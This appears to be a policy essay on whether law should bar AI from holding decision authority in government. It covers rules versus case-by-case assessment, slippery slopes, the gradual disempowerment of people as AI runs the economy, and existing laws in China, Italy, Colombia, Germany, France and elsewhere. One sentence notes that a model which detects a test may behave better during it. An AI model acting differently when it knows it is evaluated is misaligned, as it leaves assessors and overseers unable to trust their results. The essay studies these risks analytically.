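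The boundary is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. It would stop an AI from deciding parking permits, where errors do little harm and are easy to correct. It would not have stopped Robodebt, because people chose the unlawful formula. But Schauer points out that a procedure expected to produce six mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one expected to produce ten, even if some of the six look absurd. Officials who may depart from a rule whenever it seems wrong will sometimes depart from it when it is right. He doesn't think the comparison always favours rules, and has some sympathy for the view that people worry too much about officials' mistakes and too little about the harm done when government fails to act.

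Schauer also thinks rules matter because they allocate power. Congress has no authority to rewrite the American constitution on its own, even if the result would be better. Similarly, the boundary would take away a minister's power to decide that her own department's AI is good enough to rule on people's cases.

### Why assessors may approve too much

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that people are likely to misjudge a new policy when its benefits are easier to see than its costs, or when its backers lead the evaluation. Both conditions can easily hold for AI in government. An agency can count the days it has saved within a month, while a claimant it wrongly refused may never appeal. A ministry that wants to replace 5,000 officials with software has usually promised someone the savings. The vendor may run many of the tests, and a model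 that detects a test may behave better during it. Schauer adds that officials who can reconsider the limits on their own role usually decide in favour of more power.

Even honest assessors who judge cases one at a time can miss a harm that arises only when many cases add up. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, gives the example of walking on grass, which is harmless when one person does it but not when 10,000 do. Suppose 40 agencies each hand one class of decisions to AI. Each can reasonably plan to borrow staff from the others if its system fails. Once all 40 have handed over their decisions, none has staff to lend, even though no single assessment was careless. Parliament could cap the total number of handovers, but that would also be a fixed rule.

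A fixed rule should also make breaches easier to prove. If no AI may refuse asylum, a rejected applicant only has to show that an AI refused her. She would have to show much more under a rule that lets AI refuse asylum when the risk is acceptable, because she would need to prove that the assessors misjudged the risk, using documents that the ministry and its vendor hold.

This advantage is limited because applying the rule still takes some judgment. Whether an AI holds decision authority depends on whether an official could realistically have chosen otherwise, and people can argue about that for years. Parliament could make the question easier by listing acts that only a person may perform, such as sentencing, and setting a minimum time for reviewing each file, though an official could still let that time pass without reading the file.

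Finally, a ban is easier to keep if it comes early. Before any AI officials exist, no company earns money from them, the agencies still have their staff, and no party knows whether the machines would favour its opponents. But lawmakers also know least then. In 1865 the British parliament required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and it didn't exempt light motor cars until 1896.

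### An invented example

A simple calculation shows when a ban does better than assessment. All the numbers are invented. Suppose agencies propose giving decision authority to AI in many different jobs. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *H* the harm each of those does if it goes ahead, and *B* the benefit of each good proposal compared with leaving people in charge. Assessors wrongly approve a share *a* of the harmful proposals and wrongly refuse a share *r* of the good ones. A ban avoids all the harm and gives up all the benefit, so it wins when

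*q* · *a* · *H* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) · *B*.

If *q* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *B* = 1, then out of 1,000 proposals, assessors approve 20 of the 100 harmful ones and 810 of the 900 good ones. A ban is better if 20*H* is more than 810, or *H* is more than 40.5. So a ban can be the better policy even when almost 98% of approved uses are good, if each bad one does more than about 40 times as much harm as a good one does good.

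| Change from the original numbers | A ban wins if *H* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 |
| Assessors wrongly approve 2% of harmful proposals, not 20% | 405 |
| Assessors never refuse a good proposal | 45 |
| Political pressure doubles wrong approvals to 40% | 20.25 |
| Only 1% of proposals are harmful | 445.5 |
| Strict assessors wrongly approve 5% and wrongly refuse 50% | 90 |

Wrong approvals matter far more here than wrong refusals. The strict assessors in the last row reject half the good proposals, yet a ban beats them only if the harm is more than twice as large as in the original case. A ban is equivalent to an assessor who refuses every proposal. A government that could keep its assessors as strict as it liked would often do better with them than with a ban, provided they could tell good proposals from bad ones with any reliability. Much of the case for a fixed rule therefore depends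 on whether assessors would stay strict under pressure, which is a question about institutions more than about AI.

The fifth row is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban. As AI improves, *q* should fall and *B* should rise, and both changes favour assessment. Supporters of a ban can answer that *H* may rise too, because a failure could be irreversible or affect every ministry that uses the same model. They can also appeal to the argument from legitimacy, which this kind of calculation can't settle.

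### How slippery the slope is

Supporters of a fixed line often say that small delegations lead to large ones. Volokh treats this as a claim that taking one step, which may be good in itself, makes it materially more likely that other people will later take a step you oppose. Pointing out that the two steps differ in principle doesn't answer this claim, because later voters and judges may not draw the line there. But anyone who makes the claim should be able to explain how the first step would make the second more likely.

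A benefits office might start by letting AI draft its letters. It might then let AI recommend decisions, because this would cost less now that the office has digitised its files and paid for the security checks. Volokh's example of this effect is a gun register, which would make confiscation cheaper because the government would know whose homes to search. The benefits office might next let the AI decide easy claims, after a favourable evaluation that counted the time saved but not the wrongful refusals.

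Letting the AI decide only the easy claims may not last, because staff have to sort them from the hard ones and defend how they sorted them. The office can avoid that work by letting the AI decide every claim. Volokh argues in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that a middle position can become untenable when it is burdensome to administer.

The benefits office might next let an AI hear the appeals, and a shift in *political power* could make that step easier. Volokh imagines an electorate split evenly between gun owners, 80% of whom oppose a handgun ban, and non-owners, 75% of whom support it. The ban loses by 52.5% to 47.5%. If a milder law discourages people from buying guns until owners are only 40% of voters, the ban wins with 53%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, the officials most likely to object to an AI appeals panel would already have left the office, and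 the vendor would have more money for lobbying.

The step from there to an AI that writes the benefit laws is harder to explain, because ministers and legislators, who gave away only the clerks' power in the earlier steps, would be giving away their own. They might come to follow AI advice without thinking, but the boundary allows advice, so it wouldn't prevent that. A gradual slide therefore looks most likely in agencies and lower courts, and much less likely near the top of government.

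LaFollette thinks people should mostly avoid slippery-slope arguments, because they are often vague and are mainly used to defend the status quo. In 1846, an American preacher opposed freeing enslaved people because Black men might then become governors and judges. The prediction was correct, and there was nothing wrong with the outcome. An argument like this is only as good as the reasons for thinking the last step is bad. LaFollette also complains that people treat a probable slide as a certain one. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last step is about 17%.

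A later government could refuse the bad step, but it would need a reason. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) points out that actions in law and policy usually need a justification, so a slippery slope is first of all a series of arguments. Suppose a government lets AI decide benefit claims because it makes fewer mistakes than officials. The same reason would apply to asylum and sentencing, and eventually to the minister's own job. To stop anywhere, the government needs a reason unconnected with accuracy. Supporters of the boundary believe they have one, while people who care only about accuracy don't and wouldn't see an accurate AI minister as a disaster.

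Volokh notes that firm limits can also make small steps safer. People who trust that a constitutional right will hold are more willing to accept minor restrictions on it. Similarly, legislators who were sure that AI would never decide cases might be more willing to let it draft and advise.

### What the EU and AI Now would ban

The European Union's AI Act combines fixed rules with case-by-case judgment. It prohibits a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result. It classes many other uses as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits and some kinds of assistance to judges. Providers may sell high-risk systems if they meet conditions such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of these uses, the Act relies on providers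 to check their own compliance, although they have an obvious interest in finding that they comply.

Even the EU AI Act's prohibitions contain standards. Part of the ban on social scoring applies only when the resulting treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate", which somebody has to judge. Another prohibition stops authorities from relying "solely" on profiling to predict that a person will commit a crime, which leaves room for the same evasion as that word does in data protection law.

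The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, wants many more prohibitions. Its 2023 framework *Zero Trust AI Governance*, published with the campaign groups Accountable Tech and EPIC, calls for "bold, easily administrable, bright-line rules". It argues that the industry favours slow, complicated regulation that is hard to enforce and leaves people to seek redress after they have been harmed. Where there is no ban, it would make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, a Tech Policy Press article setting out the institute's position, also calls for bright lines and for testing before deployment.

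AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* calls for American states to ban uses of AI on both sides of the line between government and the economy: predictive policing and all military applications, but also denying health insurance claims and helping to extract oil. It stops short of banning some government uses that a fixed boundary would forbid. It recommends that local governments avoid algorithms for critical decisions about people's lives, but where they use them anyway, it calls for notice, a right to opt out and an appeal to a human reviewer.

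The AI Now Institute says that these systems still cause harm even when agencies use the best available safeguards, and cites Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. The city worked hard to remove bias, but a pilot found that the model was still biased, which supports the institute's doubts about safeguards. Amsterdam then abandoned the model, as a good assessor should, so the case also supports case-by-case assessment.

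### Bans that expire and bans with a narrower scope

An unsure legislature could pass a ban that expires after, say, five years unless legislators vote to renew it. This suits people whose main worry is that nobody can yet verify how an AI would behave in office, because the evidence may change. It is much less suitable for people who object on grounds of legitimacy. The deadline also gives vendors a date to prepare for. If each renewal vote has a 90% chance of passing, the ban has only a 35% chance of surviving ten votes.

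The legislature could instead keep the ban in place and make the permission expire. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes something close to this for the United States. Congress would prohibit AI by default in a set of protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a particular system for one of these, the president would have to submit its design, safeguards and test results to Congress, which would have to pass a law approving it. In risky cases the approval could lapse after a fixed time, or become void if the government broke its conditions. Officials who knowingly deployed a system without approval would face civil and criminal penalties.

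The institute compares this plan with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. A few AI systems might one day do the work of whole departments, so choosing them could matter as much as choosing department heads. The institute also argues that lawmakers can't write rules in advance for every design choice, but can judge a specific system much more easily. The plan is weaker than the boundary because AI could still hold a governance role if Congress agreed. It does specify who may make exceptions, which is the use of rules that Schauer emphasises.

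The obvious weakness is Congress, which the institute describes as gridlocked and unpopular. The institute wants a new congressional office with its own AI experts. If a deadlocked legislature fails to vote, AI gains authority when a ban expires but loses it when a permission expires. In the second case, the agency needs enough trained people to take over the work. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) applies a similar idea to cities, which would have to recommission their AI systems periodically.

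A third possibility is to make the ban a presumption, which officials follow unless there is a very strong reason not to. Schauer thinks American law already treats many rules this way. A government could then let AI allocate hospital beds in a pandemic without giving up the ban in ordinary times. But leaders who want more power often say there is an emergency.

A ban could also cover only the highest offices, such as ministers, legislators and constitutional judges. The invented example gives this some support, since *H* is probably largest in those offices. Keeping people in a few hundred posts would give up little of AI's benefit, because AI could still decide the asylum and benefit claims where human inconsistency does so much damage. This narrower ban would also preserve human control over policy aims, which is much of what the argument from legitimacy is meant to protect.

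But it would offer no protection in the agencies and lower courts, where one exception is most likely to lead to another and where most people deal with the state. It would also do little to prevent coups, which depend more on police and soldiers than on ministers. People whose main fear is concentrated power would do better with a ban organised by function, like the institute's list of protected uses, that covered police constables before the minister of culture.

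## Whether the boundary can hold if AI runs the economy

A ban could cover every government office or only the police and the cabinet, but the proposal would still let AI do as much of the economy's work as owners want. The main objection to this combination is that AI's role in the economy might defeat the ban. If AI produces nearly all the wealth, it may matter little that people hold every office.

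Suppose that in 2045 a human finance minister wants to tax data centres. Ten companies, run almost entirely by AI, pay 80% of the country's taxes in equal shares. Their systems calculate that moving abroad would be more profitable than paying the new tax, and the companies tell her this. Each company that left would reduce tax revenue by 8%, so she drops the tax. Nobody has broken the ban on AI holding government power, because no AI made a binding decision and the minister was free to go ahead.

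### Six steps to disempowerment

The fullest account of how this could happen comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They don't assume that any AI seeks power or that its abilities suddenly leap ahead. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can work without human labour and thought.
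3. If AI does the work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. These systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

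A lender that profits from late fees illustrates the fourth step. It already has a reason to write confusing letters, and with AI it could test a thousand versions and send each customer the one most likely to make them miss a payment.

The second step matters most for the boundary. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives even a selfish government some reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on a blog his team runs at OpenAI, argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers and police willing to serve and workers willing to pay taxes. He thinks people could lose their power even if they kept voting for representatives.

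Workers could lose their leverage over the government without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose workers earn 60% of a country's income, and the government taxes all income at the same rate. If every worker goes on strike, the government loses at least 60% of its revenue, and probably much more, because most machines stop too. Now suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger while wages stay the same. Workers then earn 6% of the total and the machines keep running without them, so a general strike that would once have brought down the government costs it 6% of its revenue.

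But a state can need people's labour without giving them any influence. The American South depended on enslaved workers, and that dependence gave slave owners a reason to use more force. Labour gives people power only if they can withhold it, which usually takes legal rights and organisation. So history is less reassuring than the second step suggests, though people who can strike now would still be worse off without that ability.

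Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could stop depending on people's cooperation. The boundary would preserve some of that dependence, because the state would still need human judges and senior officials, who could refuse to cooperate. But it would not keep the state dependent on people for taxes, and it would do little to keep it dependent on human soldiers if obedient robots count as equipment. Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits on AI's influence, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, but regard them as "stopgaps".

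### How economy, culture and state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over economic work, people also become less able to protect themselves by using their influence in other parts of society. For example, truck drivers who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that protects them, or persuade the public to boycott driverless freight. But the freight company now has more money for lobbying and advertising, while the drivers' union has fewer members paying dues. The government also collects more tax from the company and less from the drivers. If it then loosens the rules on automation, the company grows further.

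Culture is the least familiar part of the account. Until recently, people wrote all the songs, news stories and political arguments, and other people decided which to pass on, so ideas that were very bad for their audience were at least somewhat less likely to spread. If AI systems write most of what people read, and are also the friends they discuss it with, ideas could spread because they serve a company's interests or because AI systems tend to repeat them. The displaced drivers might then come to see their situation as natural and not ask the government for anything.

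Each of these effects could also run the other way. Unemployed drivers have more time to protest, and politicians who want their votes have a reason to promise help. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that the harmful effects reinforce one another, but they don't measure whether these effects would outweigh the backlash. Economists and political scientists who take the danger seriously differ on how likely it is. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar future, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could ever produce a bureaucracy without people in it.

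### The intelligence curse and the evidence from oil

Some governments already get most of their money without needing much from their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy with states that depend on oil revenue. A government that taxes workers gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more, but one funded by oil has much less reason to build them. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that depend on AI revenue to have even less reason to invest in people, because oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries, and because oil eventually runs out.

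Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-lived autocrats and similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and bought support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

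*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) began the modern statistical debate, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other factors, and this was true outside the Middle East too. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of them. They can afford larger security forces. And their people are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make populations more politically demanding.

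In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries with each other can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it produced oil. So they compared each country with itself over time, using data back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed that there was no evidence of this up to the 1970s, but found a pronounced negative effect on democracy from about 1980. A likely reason is that many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, so the profits began to go to rulers instead of foreign companies. Other researchers have disputed whether the later effect still appears after small changes in method.

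In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is some of the best evidence for Drago and Laine's argument, because it suggests that rulers share more power when oil revenue falls and they need their citizens again.

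The exceptions are important for countries that are already democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points to Norway, Canada and Denmark, which produce a lot of oil and remain stable democracies, and to Latin America, where oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Ross's (2015) review of the research, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from destroying democracies. An established democracy that becomes rich from AI might resemble Norway, while citizens of a dictatorship could lose one of their few means of forcing change. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to staff its police and hospitals, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people's work.

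### Competition between firms and between states

A country could avoid all this by keeping people at work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would put it at a disadvantage. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose customers to a cheaper rival. A state that protected those managers' jobs would fall behind states that didn't, and would eventually have less money for weapons.

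Competition between countries puts much less pressure on the boundary than on a ban that also covered the economy. Suppose three countries start with economies of equal size. The first lets AI run its factories and offices and grows by 10% a year. The second insists on human workers and grows by 3%. The third lets AI run its economy but keeps people in government, and that slower government lowers its growth to 9.5%. After 20 years, the first economy is 3.7 times as large as the second, but the third is only about 9% smaller than the first, a loss many voters would accept to govern themselves.

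These growth rates are invented, and the losses from barring AI from government could be far greater in war, where a general who needs an hour to decide may lose to a machine that needs a second. Outside the military, though, a country can bear those losses because it allows AI in the economy. A country that restricts AI in business to protect its democracy gives up this advantage, and a country that doesn't restrict it faces the finance minister's problem.

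### Whether anyone chose this

In *The Silent Consensus* (November 2026), Ball rejects the belief that AI must end up running the institutions that people run now. As evidence, he argues that someone who held that belief five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI would be like, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The essay is based on a Harvard lecture in which, according to The Harvard Crimson, he said that the AI industry has plenty of plans for the technology but no "positive vision for our institutional future".

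That is a fair criticism of people who predicted rapid displacement, and slow change would give governments more time to adapt. But it is weaker evidence about how far displacement will eventually go. Employers may have kept their staff because AI still made too many mistakes to work alone, or because companies take years to reorganise, and both reasons may be temporary.

The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball admits he could be wrong. He said that if AI-run companies start to outcompete human-run ones, people may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles. The boundary would permit such companies. Ball's remedy is to balance power among many people and organisations so that none can dominate the rest. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for limits that exist only on paper. A ban on AI officials would be such a barrier unless someone had both the power and a reason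 to enforce it.

Lovely thinks the important decision is an earlier one, whether to build AI that can replace human labor at all. Amodei has described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans", and Lovely asks whether the public of any country would vote to build one. When Anthropic helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the written principles for its models, it asked how they would adjust the technology but not whether it should exist.

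Supporters of the boundary can reply that nobody voted for the tractor or the internet either. Democracies mostly let people invent and sell things, and legislators step in when they see harm. This is a good reply as long as AI in business doesn't affect who governs. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a decision to let AI replace most workers is also a decision about who will govern, and it needs public consent as much as appointing an AI minister would.

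Lovely's objection would defeat the case for allowing AI in the economy only if voters would refuse. Lovely is sure they would but cites no poll or referendum, and people promised a large share of the profits might say yes. A refusal would also have to bind companies abroad, or the machines would come from elsewhere. And the vote would have to happen while a strike or a tax revolt could still hurt a government that ignored the result.

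### Churches and armies

Many democracies already keep one powerful institution, the army, out of government. An army could usually overthrow its own government by force, yet in these countries generals have obeyed civilians for generations. So strength doesn't automatically turn into political power, though the argument for gradual disempowerment might suggest that it does.

These separations have always been incomplete. Since 1947, American law has required a retired officer to spend several years out of uniform before becoming secretary of defense. Congress waived the rule for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021, and civilian control survived all three waivers. In Chile, by contrast, the army had a reputation for staying out of politics until it seized power in 1973.

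Civilian control of the military works partly because armies depend on civilians for money. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so generals must regularly ask for more. If AI ran the economy, the dependence would be reversed, because the government would need taxes from AI-run companies more than those companies would need government money.

The history of the church fits this problem better, because medieval churches had wealth of their own. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State*, which credits the comparison to the law professor Margaret Hu, describes how princes seized the Church's mints and monastery lands, and how more than a century of religious conflict followed. In France, revolutionaries nationalised church property in 1789, long before the law of 1905 formally separated church and state.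 In England, 26 Church of England bishops still sit in the House of Lords. Rulers often took away a church's economic power long before ending its political role, whereas the boundary would let AI's economic power grow without limit.

The comparison supports the boundary only if AI-run companies keep needing something that people can withhold. Electricity, land and the courts' protection of property are plausible candidates. A government that controlled these could refuse to give in to the ten companies' threats, or even take over their data centres, but only if it didn't have to rely on the companies' own AI to do so.

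### Redistribution and limits on political spending

A government could also tax AI companies heavily and share the money among everyone. This would deal with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it only shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People who once had wages, savings and a vote would depend on the vote to protect everything else. Amodei once imagined an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) makes the related complaint that such an economy would turn the machines into parents who provide for human children.

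Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half its funding, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend has to compete for funds like any other programme. Owning shares in AI companies directly would give people a stronger claim than an annual payment does, but they would still need a state willing to enforce that claim.

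But Alaskans could respond by voting. The dividend became a major issue in the 2018 election for governor, and a candidate who promised to restore the full payment won. Pensioners also offer some hope. Most no longer work and few could fight, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, largely because they vote. This is limited evidence that votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, because pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. Redistribution would preserve human influence only if votes still influenced governments when nearly everyone was in the pensioners' position.

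Legislators could also try to stop wealth from buying political influence. American law already bars foreign companies from spending money on elections, and a country could bar AI systems too. That would cover AIs that owned property, which Salib and Goldstein propose allowing, but not the likelier case of an AI-run company with human owners. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held since 2010 that companies have a constitutional right to spend money independently on political speech. Britain caps what candidates and parties may spend, so a stricter rule is possible.

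Yet the ten companies changed the finance minister's mind without donating to anyone. Spending limits would be enough only if wealth influenced politics mainly through campaigns and lobbying. To weaken companies' threat to leave, countries would have to agree not to undercut one another. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but the United States later negotiated an exemption from much of it for its own companies.

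### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

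As a shared measure they suggest *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4, which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but to compare scores, labs would have to use the same text and divide it into words the same way. The score also doesn't directly measure whether a model can run a company or deceive an inspector.

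Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They say only that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026) calls their essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. This criticism is harsh, since a first proposal can leave details for later negotiation, but a lab could accept everything in this one without changing its plans.

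Even a strict limit on superintelligence might not prevent gradual disempowerment, which depends on AI's cost as much as on its ability. An AI that matched an average accountant and cost $1 an hour to run would be far from superintelligent, but few accountants could live on what they would have to charge to compete with it. A cap would protect people's economic power only if labs everywhere stopped before AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people. Altman and Brockman, however, consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

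A looser cap could still help the boundary hold by keeping AI from becoming too capable for people to check its work. The finance minister could then at least find out whether the ten companies were telling the truth about leaving.

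## Where the law already draws a line

OpenAI's limits on capability are still a proposal, but several countries already reserve some decisions for people. No country has adopted the whole boundary. Each rule or bill covers one kind of power, such as judging, administrative discretion or the use of force. Some forbid a machine to make the decision, while others allow it if a person takes part at some point, even if only after a complaint.

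### Judges

China has the most absolute rule. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may never replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the ruling.

The same opinion encourages courts to use AI at almost every stage of a case. Chinese courts also have software that warns when a draft sentence departs from sentences in similar cases. Judges have the right to stop using such tools, but a judge who dislikes explaining every departure to her superiors may still follow the software nearly every time. She would formally keep the authority to decide, and the opinion sets no specific penalty for a court where judges routinely follow the software in this way.

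Italy has enacted a similar rule. Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the magistrate every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. If the law reserved only the final ruling, a judge could sign a judgment that relied on a model's output to determine which witnesses were credible.

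Law 132 also comes unusually close to both halves of the proposal. Article 5 commits the state to promoting AI in the productive sectors of the economy. Article 14 allows public administrations to use AI only to support a person, who keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. But Italy restricts AI in the private sector too. A doctor in a private clinic must make the clinical decision herself, and lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own. The proposal would leave both cases to the market and the general law.

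Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 states a penalty. A litigant who suspects that a model weighed the evidence would have to appeal and show what happened in the judge's office. Article 15 also lets the Ministry of Justice authorise the use of AI in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act fully applies. The ministry could therefore choose the software that judges use in cases against the government. Two weeks after the law's publication, the CSM, the governing council of Italy's judges, adopted its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), which invoke judges' autonomy and independence. The law professor Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, still finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law.

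Colombia's rule came out of a lawsuit by the mother of an autistic boy against his health insurer over charges for his treatment and transport to therapy. In January 2023, the judge who heard the appeal asked ChatGPT legal questions about the boy's rights and copied the questions and answers into his judgment. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found that this had not violated the right to due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he turned to the chatbot. But the court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges must disclose their use of it and check its output.

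The order in which the judge worked therefore showed who had decided. This test is sensible but easy to evade, because usually only the judge knows when he opened the chatbot. The court instructed the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the judiciary, to circulate the ruling to every court in the country. *ABC de la Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Consejo's short guide for judges, carries out that instruction. Getting most judges to read the ruling may prevent more misuse than leaving litigants to discover it.

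The EU's AI Act is less strict than any of these. It classes AI as high-risk if it helps a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. This classification puts duties on the provider but doesn't ban the system. The Act's preamble states that AI should support judges and not replace them, but a preamble only guides interpretation. No article of the Act prohibits a country from letting a machine decide small claims, so banning AI judges is mainly a matter for national law.

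Even these duties are not yet in force. Lawmakers originally set them for August 2026, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Union amendments that delayed them also put its central AI Office in sole charge of many systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, but left AI for the administration of justice under national supervision.

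### Officials with discretion

German law limits automation by the type of decision. Under Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A margin of assessment applies to judgments that courts review only in part, such as the grade for an oral exam.

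The section has been in force since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling note. The broadcasting fee is a typical use. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters send out fee notices automatically, again only where nobody has discretion or a margin of assessment. A household that owes a fixed sum loses little if no official considers its case.

Section 35a is narrow. It doesn't govern tax and social security, the fields where agencies make the most decisions. Those fields have their own codes, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and don't expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Section 35a also restricts only *fully* automated decisions, so it doesn't apply once an official signs the decision. An older rule then provides some protection, because German courts can annul a decision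 if the official never exercised the discretion the law gave her. An official who signed every recommendation unread would break that rule, though an applicant would struggle to prove it.

French law draws the line mainly by the kind of algorithm used. In 2018, senators challenged a bill that let agencies make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that officials would stop considering people's circumstances, and that a self-learning algorithm would in effect write its own regulations, a power the constitution gives the prime minister. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the bill because an algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the agency had fixed in advance.

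The council relied on three safeguards. The agency must say in its decision that it used an algorithm, and explain its main features on request. If it can't explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who complains to the agency must get a second decision that doesn't rest only on the algorithm. And the agency may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

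The council then added a limit on self-learning systems. The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it treated their case. It therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and validation. If researchers learned to explain every change a model made to itself, and officials checked and approved those changes, the French rule would no longer prevent an agency from relying solely on such a model.

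A large language model doesn't fit the rule neatly. It may stay the same for months after its developer finishes training it, so it doesn't revise its own rules. But no official fixed its criteria in advance, and nobody can yet explain in detail how it reached an answer. An agency probably couldn't let one decide alone under the council's reasoning.

Sweden is much more permissive. Since July 2018, its Administrative Procedure Act has let one official, several officials together, or an automated system make a decision. The clause has no exception for discretionary decisions and requires no further statute for each use. Since 2022, Swedish municipalities have also been able to automate many of their decisions. People can still demand reasons and appeal, and data protection law still applies, but an agency could give an AI a governance role without another vote in parliament. A draft law on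 the Austrian Parliament's website would also allow fully automated written decisions, both in ordinary administration and in proceedings to penalise administrative offences.

According to LegiList's *A 7278* (2025), a New York bill would prohibit state agencies from using language models or any other AI to make decisions that affect people's rights, benefits or services. An agency's own staff would have to make those decisions, so the agency couldn't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor that uses AI.

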